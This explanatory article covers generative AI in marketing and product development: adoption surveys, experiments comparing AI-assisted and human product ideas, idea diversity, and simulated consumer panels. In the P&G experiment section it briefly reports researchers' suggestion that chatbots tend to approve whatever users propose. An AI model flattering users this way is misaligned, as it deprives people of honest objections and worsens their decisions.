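# Generative AI in marketing and product development: uses, effects on consumers and ethical concerns

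## What is generative AI used for in marketing and product development?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from an instruction. Companies use it to study their customers, come up with and sketch new products, write and illustrate advertisements, create content for online shops and answer shoppers' questions. Most of these uses date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Sales and marketing is now the most common business use of AI in the United States. This use is disputed because AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but those advertisements can mislead the people who see them.

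Marketing departments were using analytical AI for years before they adopted generative AI. Analytical AI sorts data and makes predictions, such as which customers are about to leave or which of two advertisements a visitor is more likely to click. Generative AI creates content, such as the advertisements themselves. Many adoption surveys refer only to "AI", so their results include both kinds.

### How the models work, and why marketers took them up

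Most text tools run on a large language model. Developers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write a slogan, the program passes the instruction to the model, gets back a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is partly random, so the same instruction can produce many different slogans to choose from. This basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a model can fluently cite a clinical trial that never took place. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and developers reduce them with further training and search tools.

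For many image models, developers instead add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the user's description as a guide. The result may be a picture of a bottle on wet stone, made without anyone photographing that scene.

Marketing consists largely of text, images and guesses about people. *AI Is Transforming How Brands Connect With Their Audiences* (Steen, 2026) reports that K. Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, described marketing at a Stanford conference as "persuasion using unstructured data", meaning language, pictures, stories and conversations instead of tables of figures. He argued that modern AI is at its best with this material. Generative AI also suits marketing because a bad draft of a slogan does almost no harm, and a person can reject it in seconds.

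### One product from research to sale

A company that wants to launch a new shampoo might start by finding out what people dislike about the ones they already have. It can draw on messy material such as shop reviews, recorded calls and comments under hair-care videos. A language model can group ten thousand reviews by complaint and summarise each group, including reviews in languages that nobody on the team reads. Companies also buy this kind of research from specialists such as Black Swan Data, which uses predictive AI to forecast demand. *Applying Generative AI Across the Marketing Strategy Framework*, a textbook chapter from MyEducator, presents Black Swan Data as a pioneer. Some companies go further and have a model answer questionnaires in place of customers.

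If reviews show that swimmers complain about chlorine, a product team can ask a model for many product concepts and keep only a few. Mitsui Chemicals, a Japanese manufacturer, has used AI to look for new applications for its products. It loaded more than 5 million data points from outside sources into IBM Watson, IBM's data-analysis software, and analysed them alongside a dictionary of its products, which then grew nearly tenfold, according to a table by the marketing scholars V. Kumar, Philip Kotler, Shaphali Gupta and Bharath Rajan, reprinted by Saylor Academy, a provider of free online courses. The larger dictionary is a better search tool, but its growth doesn't show how many of the applications became products that anyone bought.

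Designers can then use generative AI to create dozens of pictures of the bottle and label in an hour, and revise them by typing the changes they want. IBM's *Generative AI in marketing* gives the example of Adobe's Generative Fill, which lets staff edit images with plain-language instructions. The model produces only a picture at this stage, so engineers still have to find out whether a factory can mould the bottle and whether it leaks.

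The shampoo company could advertise as Coca-Cola did, by letting fans make their own pictures from its branded components. Coca-Cola's fans produced 120,000 images in 11 days without any paid advertising, and spent an average of eight minutes on the site. A company can also have an advertising business adapt its advertisements. Seedtag's system, Liz, fits an advertisement to the content of the web page around it, so a shampoo advertisement beside an article on swimming might mention chlorine. Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites, has built a generative tool into its platform.

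A product page needs a title, a description, pictures and often a dozen translations. One large online retailer has tested generative AI on its shoppers in randomised experiments. Companies have also begun to write their product pages for AI search tools, hoping that their products will appear when shoppers ask a chatbot what to buy.

Last, the shopper asks whether the shampoo is safe for dyed hair, and a chatbot looks up the product data and writes a reply. The American airline JetBlue has used generative AI in its customer chats and saved 280 seconds per chat, or 73,000 hours of staff time in one quarter, which implies about 940,000 chats. JetBlue's use is closer to customer service than to selling. Steen describes research on sales calls by Oded Netzer of Columbia Business School, in which a language model could detect within the first 30 seconds that the salesperson had the wrong person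 on the line, and by 60 seconds could pick up signs that the customer was not interested.

The Coca-Cola, Seedtag and JetBlue cases also come from the table by Kumar and his co-authors, which covers a broad range of uses. Its example of "augmented marketing" is a pair of glasses that suggests replies to people with social anxiety. The cases show that companies use these tools, but not whether the tools work better than earlier methods, because there is no comparison with what would have happened without them.

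### How many companies use it

Estimates of adoption range from under a fifth of companies to nearly nine in ten, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions.

The CMO Survey's *Highlights and Insights Report 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed figures on marketing itself. Christine Moorman of Duke University and her team contacted 2,111 marketing leaders at American companies in January 2026, and 308 replied. On average, they estimated that their companies used generative AI in marketing activities 22.4% of the time, up from 15.1% in 2025 and 7.0% in 2024. Hardly any companies record this, so the figures are senior managers' impressions, but the upward trend is clear. Companies that sell goods to consumers reported the lowest use of the four broad sectors, at 18.9%.

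The same managers selected the purposes for which they use AI of any kind. Content creation was the most common at 73.9%, up from 49.2% in the autumn of 2023, ahead of personalising content (65.4%) and deciding whom to target (45.2%). Getting their content into AI-generated search results was selected by 41.5%. For makers of packaged consumer goods, *Marketing Has an AI Problem* (Moorman, Michel and Romola) reports 64.7% for content creation and only 29.4% for targeting. Fewer than thirty such companies took part, so a few answers could change either figure substantially.

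Official statistics, which cover businesses of every kind, show much lower use. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the same agency, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Sales and marketing was the most common function. Modern Distribution Management's *Census* reports that 52% of the firms using AI used it there, which is roughly one in eleven of all American firms. Overall use is similar in the European Union, where data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, puts it at 20.0% of businesses in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Just over a third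 of European firms with AI used it for marketing and sales, according to IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*, whose figures are probably for 2024.

*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, gives a far higher figure (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people it surveyed in May and June 2026 said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so very small businesses have little influence on the result. Marketing leaders spend 15.3% of their budgets on AI, according to the research firm Gartner (2026), though only 30% consider themselves ready to use it at scale. Business Chief's *Gartner* puts the sample at more than 400 leaders in North America, the UK and Europe, and the average marketing budget at 7.8% of company revenue.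 AI in marketing would therefore cost these companies a little over 1% of revenue.

In the Census data, 23% of firms reported that workers used AI for job tasks, but only 18% reported using it in a business function, so some workers probably use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that employees at about one in five of the state's businesses used tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, the vast majority for writing and editing.

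Advertising platforms also offer generated text and images in the form customers use to order advertisements. A shop owner who accepts a suggested headline has used generative AI, but may well answer "no" when the Census Bureau asks about AI use. This route could be the larger one. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took $63.06 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). That figure gives an idea of how many advertisements pass through one such system, but it doesn't show how many advertisers use the generative features.

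### How researchers measure the effects

Suppose the shampoo company shows advertisement A 100,000 times and gets 800 clicks, and 40 of the people who click buy the shampoo. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement was shown, which is 800 / 100,000, or 0.8%. The conversion rate is the share of people who click (or, for a shop, the share of visitors) who buy, which is 40 / 800, or 5%. Advertisement B, also shown 100,000 times, gets 1,200 clicks and 36 purchases, so its click-through rate is higher (1.2%) but its conversion rate is lower (3%). A study that reports only clicks can therefore favour an advertisement that attracts more curious people but sells less.

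Purchase intent is how likely people say they are to buy a product, usually on a five-point scale. It is cheap to collect, and a company can measure it before the product exists, but respondents don't have to buy anything. Yingting Wen and Sandra Laporte used purchase intentions to compare social media posts by the ChatGPT 4 model with posts by human copywriters. The model's posts did better when they carried no brand name, according to the summary in the American Marketing Association's *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing Special Issue*. In the same issue, Manhui Jin and colleagues found that people who only evaluated content showed no significant preference between human and AI work, but when they had to decide whether to take advice, they preferred advice from humans.

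A study's design matters as much as what it measures. In a field experiment, researchers assign real shoppers at random, for example by having the website's software show the AI-written page to a randomly chosen half of visitors. Because chance alone divides the groups, a difference in sales larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the page. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare pairs that arose without random assignment, such as two advertisements for the same shampoo in the same week, one made with AI and one without. The weakness is that somebody chose when to use AI. If the company saved it for its least important campaigns, the AI advertisements might do worse for reasons unrelated to AI. In a survey, researchers ask people what they think or would do. They can also randomise which version each respondent sees, which makes the cause clear, but they are still measuring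 only the effect on people's answers.

### Claimed opportunities and alleged hazards

*How generative AI is shaping the future of marketing* (Grewal, Satornino and colleagues, 2024) sorts uses of the technology by two choices a company makes: whether the model works from general or customised input, and how much people intervene before the output reaches anyone. For the shampoo, the four combinations might look like this.

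| | People check the output | Output goes out almost unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **General input** | A copywriter asks ChatGPT for slogans and rewrites the best one | A platform generates headlines and runs them |
| **Customised input** | A model trained on the brand's old product pages drafts a new one, and a chemist checks the claims | A chatbot with access to company data answers shoppers live |

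Customised input fits the brand better, but the company has to expose its own data, perhaps including customers' records. Checking the output catches invented claims but takes up some of the time the tool saves. In the Academy of Marketing Science's *How Generative AI is Changing the Future of Marketing*, Grewal and his co-authors advise companies to treat high-stakes tasks differently from low-risk ones. They based their framework for sorting these decisions on their own earlier research, recent scholarship and conversations with managers, but did not test whether companies that follow it do better.

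Advocates say generative AI cuts costs, speeds up work, increases variety and opens such work to small firms that could never afford an agency. A Bocconi University summary of work by Paola Cillo and Gaia Rubera cites predictions of up to 15% higher marketing productivity. Managers in the CMO Survey estimated that AI of all kinds had cut their marketing overheads by 14.6%. McKinsey's respondents attributed revenue gains to AI most often in marketing and sales, followed by product and service development. But only 37% said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

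Some of the alleged hazards affect customers (false claims, manipulation, misuse of personal data), while others affect artists whose work went into the models, groups stereotyped in the images and employees whose tasks disappear. Cillo and Rubera add that human creativity may decline in the long run. In *Generative AI* (Grewal, Okazaki and colleagues, 2025), the editors introduce a special issue of the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* with nine articles on the technology's benefits and risks. Erik Hermann and Stefano Puntoni propose eight ethical principles for marketers, including consumer autonomy, non-discrimination and crediting. Wolfgang Messner and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about values, and the answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and economically competitive countries, which is a drawback for marketers writing advertisements for countries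 such as Indonesia. Two articles deal with financial services, one with consumers with disabilities and one with teaching. Several of the nine offer frameworks and principles rather than measurements of harm.

Marketing scholars were slow to study the hazards of AI. *Not all sunshine and rainbows* (Labrecque, Peña and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature on AI in marketing journals and found few papers on ethics. Labrecque reports in the news site The Conversation that 33 of 290 articles published in 15 high-ranking journals over ten years, about 11%, addressed a potential "dark side". The count covers AI of every kind, and most of those ten years came before ChatGPT, so it shows how little the field had studied the hazards when generative tools arrived but doesn't cover much of what scholars have written about those tools since.

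## Does it produce better product ideas?

Two studies from 2026 found that product ideas made with generative AI scored higher than ideas from people working without it. The AI ideas were also more alike, which matters because a company usually develops only a few of the ideas it collects. Both studies ran their main tests on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which today's models far surpass. Neither study followed any idea through to sale.

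### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Between May and July 2024, researchers ran a field experiment with staff at Procter & Gamble (P&G), an American consumer-goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 791 professionals who worked in research and development (R&D) or in commercial jobs such as marketing. An earlier working paper with the same title (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) gave the number as 776, which is the number who also completed the surveys afterwards.

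The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D employee and one commercial employee, who worked together over Microsoft Teams during the one-day workshop. Participants did not know that other groups had different conditions.

Everyone worked on a real problem from their own part of the business (baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care). One problem was how to persuade people to regularly use a form of product they had never tried. Another was how to change the dose of a product that customers take, for their health. The task therefore covered packaging, communication and shop displays as well as new products. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. The AI groups used a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop) after an hour of training, so the experiment measured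 the combined effect of the tool and the training.

A panel of 22 judges then scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 for overall quality, without knowing who had written them or under which conditions. On average, about three judges read each proposal. The published article describes the judges as experts with backgrounds in business and technology; according to the working paper, they were MBA and engineering students or recent graduates. Different judges' scores for the same proposal correlated at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Random disagreement largely cancels out in the average of a hundred or more proposals, but it makes the rank of any single proposal unreliable.

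This table shows how far each group's average score was above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 0 (154 people) | +0.37 (155 people) |
| **In pairs** | +0.24 (115 pairs) | +0.39 (126 pairs) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.37 means that the average proposal from a person with AI would beat about 64% of those from people working alone without it. Raw scores were 9.6% higher. One person with AI did as well as two people without it, the finding that gave the article its title. AI helped pairs less. Their score rose from 0.24 to 0.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

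AI also more than doubled the length of the proposals, from about 380 words to nearly 900, so the judges may have rewarded length or polish. The researchers found no link between length and score among people without AI, but those proposals were too short to show how judges treat much longer ones. Correcting for typing errors made little difference. The five initial ideas are stronger evidence that AI improved the ideas themselves, because they were already better on average in the AI groups before anyone had written a full proposal.

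Part of the gain came from AI supplying knowledge that participants lacked. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals without it, while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher. The working paper also reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task. Participants with AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration, but they were less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth.

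Working alone with AI compares less well when only the very best proposals are counted. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with just under 8% from individuals with AI and 5.8% from individuals without it. The two figures for individuals are not clearly different. A company that replaced its pairs with individuals using AI might keep the same average quality but lose some of its best proposals. This is tentative, because the researchers added this analysis after planning their main tests, and the gap between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance.

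People with AI were also worse at picking their best idea. According to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the AI groups. A random pick would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to approve of whatever the user proposes, whereas a colleague may object. The ideas the AI groups chose were still better on average, because those groups had better ideas to choose from.

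P&G had an interest in the outcome. It gave money to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and four of the authors worked at the company. The researchers registered their main measures in advance, which made it harder to report only flattering results.

### AI ideas compared with students' ideas

People and AI worked together in the P&G experiment, so it can't show how good the AI's own ideas were. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) directly compared people's ideas with a model's. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, also worked on the P&G experiment.

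The human ideas came from a 2021 course in which 50 MBA students proposed physical products for college students that would sell for $50 or less. Generative AI was not yet widely available, so the students were unlikely to have used it. The researchers randomly selected 200 of these ideas and, in May 2023, had GPT-4 generate another 200. For half of these, they gave GPT-4 the same instruction as the students, and for the other half they added six successful ideas from other students. The pool included a strap for attaching a large water bottle to a backpack and an adjustable stand for textbooks.

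College-age Americans, recruited online, then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea. The researchers counted "definitely would not purchase" as 0%, "might or might not" as 50% and "definitely would" as 100%. The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4%, or 49.3% when it was given examples. These percentages are useful for comparing ideas, but they don't predict how many people would buy.

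GPT-4's lead was much larger among the highest-rated ideas than on average. GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas and students produced 5, so an AI idea was seven times as likely to reach the top tenth. A modest lead in the average can have this effect because few ideas score far above average, so a slight improvement across a whole group can multiply the number with very high ratings.

Writing style explains little of GPT-4's lead of 6 to 9 percentage points in purchase intent. To test whether GPT-4 was just better at selling its ideas, the researchers had it rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style, and new raters saw either the original or the rewritten version of each. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 points, which could be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 2.3 points. But MBA students have practice in pitching, so rewriting might have helped less practised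 writers more.

The AI ideas were less novel than the students' and much less diverse. Novelty is how new a single idea seems compared with existing products. Raters gave the students' ideas 40.6% and the two sets of AI ideas 36.7% and 36.1%. Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. To measure it, the researchers used software that turns each description into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and calculated the similarity of every pair of ideas. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and scores near 0 mean unrelated meanings. The average was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among GPT-4's.

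The students' writing also varied more in style, which could have affected this measure. When Terwiesch and colleagues had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style, 80% to 90% of the gap remained. They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies, on tasks such as finding business ideas for reusing materials and thinking of new uses for everyday objects. The AI ideas were less diverse in all three.

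Students' ideas tended to have lower purchase intent the more they differed from the closest GPT-4 idea, so GPT-4 did not overlook a large group of popular ideas. The students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both novel and popular. However, shoppers may undervalue unfamiliar products in a survey, so some of the unpopular ideas could have been better than their survey results.

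### Why the best idea matters more than the average

If a company collects 100 ideas and develops one, the other 99 have no effect on its sales, however poor they are. The quality of the best idea is therefore what matters, and it depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how widely their quality varies. This means a source that usually produces dull ideas but occasionally produces a brilliant one can be more valuable than a source whose ideas are always decent.

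The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from either study. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that the company can recognise the best one. If the 100 ideas are unrelated, the best will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Now suppose that the qualities of the ideas correlate at 0.5, because many of them are variations on one theme and tend to succeed or fail together. The quality of each idea then has a part that all the ideas share and a part of its own, and each part accounts for half the variance. The shared part is the same for all 100 ideas, so choosing the best one improves only the individual part, which has a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71. The best idea is now 0.71 × 2.5, or about 1.8, standard deviations above the mean. To match the best of the unrelated ideas, the correlated set needs an average about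 0.7 standard deviations higher.

On the same assumptions, 100 correlated ideas are worth about as much as 16 unrelated ones, and the company would need roughly 3,000 correlated ideas to make up the difference. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates that a human idea costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings and overheads, so few companies would pay people for 3,000. A model can produce them cheaply. Somebody still has to find the best one, so companies are interested in using simulated customers as judges.

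It is unclear how far this penalty applies to real AI ideas. The calculation is about ideas whose quality is correlated, but the software measured similarity in meaning, and two desk organisers can sell very differently. Purchase intent varied about as much among GPT-4's ideas as among the students'. At P&G, too, the gap between the best and worst of five ideas was about the same with and without AI. The best AI ideas therefore stood out from the rest about as much as the best human ideas did.

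A whole theme could fail at once, for instance if students stop buying things for their desks. A single survey of a single pool can't detect that risk. Competing companies could also arrive at the same products if they put similar questions to similar models. *The Cybernetic Teammate* notes that the AI-assisted proposals at P&G were more alike than those written without AI, but leaves open whether this would affect innovation in the long run.

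### Ways to get more varied ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several remedies on the same task, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The scores below are 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more variety.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random student personas | 0.757 |
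| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting a list, then making the ideas more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with the ordinary instruction | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o writing each idea in a separate session | 0.452 |

Ideas were more varied when the prompt gave the model a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, or a design constraint, such as a product that must fold flat into an envelope. This is probably because each prompt gives the model a different starting point. The link to the task seems to matter. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt barely helped, and outlandish personas such as a sentient cloud produced less variety than ordinary students did. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of them shared the same supposedly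 bold feature, a scent. Separate sessions produced the least variety. The model couldn't see its earlier ideas, so it probably kept returning to the same likely answers.

A better diversity score doesn't always mean more ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors and tried five rewordings of the prompt. Telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety. The most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the added variety may be in how the answers were worded.

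Schaeffer and colleagues were criticising a 2025 paper which argued that language models converge on the same answers, like a hive mind. One of their main objections was that it included no human answers for comparison. In the product study, students and models did the same task, so that objection doesn't apply. However, the researchers repeated the rewriting check only for their original comparison, which leaves the doubt about wording in place for the remedies in the table.

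Ideas pooled from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were statistically indistinguishable in diversity from the students' ideas. GPT-4 Turbo alone had a diversity score of 0.756, so pooling added little to the best single model. The main advantage of pooling is that a company doesn't have to know in advance which model to avoid. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

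Pooling ideas from different companies' models may help less with newer models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared answers across companies. On a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of real chatbot requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Neither set of prompts consisted of product briefs. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that models from different providers converged on similar solutions, although certain briefs and prompts made individual ideas more novel.

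To build a set of ideas from students' problems, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 student ideas and had it write ten new solutions to the problem behind each. They then picked one of the ten at random. This raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.739. Random personas did slightly better without any human ideas, so the benefit may come from varied starting points rather than from human insight.

Evidence from a metaphor-writing task favours people more strongly. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), variety was greatest when people thought of the metaphors and AI refined the wording. The refinement made the texts more alike, but the underlying ideas remained different. Even the most varied set from simulated writers was less diverse than the set from people who had received ideas from AI. Product ideas must also be useful, so the result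 may not fully apply to them.

Terwiesch and colleagues also increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000. This reduced the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea by about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. The distance was still falling at 1,000 ideas, but some student ideas remained far from anything the model produced.

The researchers scored all these sets for variety, not purchase intent, so a company that uses personas or constraints can't assume its ideas will rate as highly as the original GPT-4 set. The less popular student ideas tended to be very different from the AI ideas, so greater variety may well lower the average rating. It could still be worthwhile if it improves the best idea.

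### From an idea to a product on sale

None of these studies shows that AI leads to more successful products. At P&G, the researchers could not observe which proposals the company later developed or sold. They project that even a slightly higher chance of finding a strong concept could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Judges' ratings of how practical the proposals were did not differ significantly between the groups.

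Purchase intent is a reasonable early guide. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a 2014 study, co-written by one of them, which found that average purchase intent among target customers was the best indicator of an idea's future value. But the raters in Terwiesch's study read only a paragraph about each idea. A factory may be unable to make the product for under $50, a competitor may already sell it, or shops may refuse to stock it. Buyers may also react to visible uses of AI, such as AI-designed packaging. A convincing test would randomly assign AI to development projects and compare sales across all of them, including abandoned ones.

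One widely cited paper on AI's effects in a working laboratory is no longer credible. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the paper under his name. It reported that AI had greatly increased productivity and discovery at a materials science lab while making the scientists less happy. According to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, the Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

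Acemoglu and Autor later took concerns about the research to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. MIT announced on 16 May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and added that the author, whom it did not name, was no longer at MIT. Privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review. The P&G working paper of April 2025 had cited Toner-Rodgers on how technology affects workers' satisfaction, but the published version dropped the reference.

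## Can simulated consumers stand in for real ones in market research?

Generative models can produce product ideas faster than consumer panels can rate them, so companies have begun to simulate the panels too. In the most favourable test, simulated consumers ranked new products in much the same order as human panels did. They are much worse at predicting an individual's answers, and their estimates of how demand changes with price can be badly wrong. Most tests compare simulated answers with survey answers, not with purchases.

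Researchers call a simulated consumer a synthetic respondent, and a group of them a synthetic panel. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes such panels as routine in commercial practice. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Simile, a start-up in this market, raised $100 million in February 2026.

### How a language model answers as a consumer

The simplest method is to give the model a demographic persona. A researcher tells it to answer as, say, a 45-year-old woman in Ohio who has to watch her spending, shows it a picture and description of a new shampoo, and asks how likely she is to buy it. The researcher repeats this with other personas until the group has the same mix of ages, incomes and regions as the target market. The persona's description becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it shifts the probabilities of the words in the reply without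 changing the model itself.

A digital twin is a language model given one real person's data and told to answer as that person would. The best-known public dataset for this, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and willingness to buy products at various prices. Each person spent about 145 minutes answering. To create a twin, a researcher pastes one person's questions and answers into the prompt, adds a new question and has the model answer it. The researcher can then ask the real person the same question and compare the two answers.

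Digital twins can also be built from interviews, which a language model can conduct. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a commercial system for this in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. Software transcribes the participant's answers and sends them to a language model (GPT-5.1) with a list of topics to cover. The model writes a follow-up question or moves to the next topic, and a synthetic voice reads the question aloud. Afterwards, the interview transcript goes into the twin's prompt, either alongside survey answers or in place of them.

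Joon Sung Park and colleagues had earlier used two-hour interviews to build simulated twins of 1,052 Americans. The twins predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 83% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Personas based only on demographics scored 74% on the same measure. Deng and colleagues point out that the interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey, including politics and family background, which may have made the test easier.

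### Ranking new products

The strongest favourable result comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated ideas for personal care products, with 150 to 400 people for each product. They gave GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) the same product slides and a persona matching each respondent's demographics.

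When the researchers asked for a purchase intent rating from 1 to 5, the models nearly always replied "3". Most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore let the model reply in its own words and converted the text into a rating afterwards, a method they call semantic similarity rating. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a short answer, such as "I'd probably buy it, the price isn't too bad."
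2. Software converts the answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, from very unlikely to buy to very likely.
3. The software measures how similar the answer is to each reference statement.
4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

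Suppose the similarities to statements 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives a 0% chance of a 1, 7% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 33% of a 5, for an average of 4.0. Without the subtraction, the five chances would be almost equal, because the software gives all sentences about buying a product similar scores. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

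With GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between the spreads of simulated and human ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. The correlation between the simulated and human panels' average product ratings also reached 90% of the attainable maximum. The researchers estimated that maximum by repeatedly splitting the human respondents to each survey into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. The 57 products had very similar averages, all close to 4.0, so even two human panels would rank them somewhat differently.

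Asking directly for a number had already reached about 80% of the attainable agreement on product ranking, so the new method improved the spread of the answers more than the ranking. A realistic spread can also be misleading. When the researchers removed demographics from Gemini's prompts, the spread of ratings moved even closer to the human one (0.91), but agreement on the ranking fell from 92% to 50% of what was attainable. A company that checks only whether simulated ratings look realistic could therefore choose a panel that is poor at telling good products from bad ones.

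The models captured more than broad patterns such as "richer people buy more". A conventional statistical model, trained on half of the surveys and tested on the other half, reached only 65%. But Maier and colleagues tuned their reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on new ones. They also expect it to work best for familiar products that people discuss at length online, such as toothpaste. Two of the nine authors work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products, and the other seven work for the consultancy PyMC Labs, so both companies could gain from a favourable result.

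### Predicting individual people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of digital twins. The researchers invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods and privacy to hiring and politics, and asked the participants' twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 human participants and measured 164 preregistered outcomes. The main tests used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

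The researchers scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is one step off out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
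|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500+ questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 75% accuracy is only slightly higher than the 73% a model scores with no information about the person, and random answers score 63%. Adding the hundreds of extra answers did not make the model significantly more accurate than using demographics alone. The extra answers did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

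This result is compatible with the favourable one from the product surveys, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose people rate shampoo A at 4.2 on average and shampoo B at 3.8. A simulated panel can get that order right even if it is wrong about which people like which shampoo, because errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average. Averages are enough for a company choosing between two products, but a company deciding which customers to send an offer to needs to tell people apart, and the twins were poor at this.

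The twins' averages were also unreliable, differing from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues equate this to the error from surveying only about ten people. Maier and colleagues were comparing similar products within one category, where a constant error doesn't affect how the products rank.

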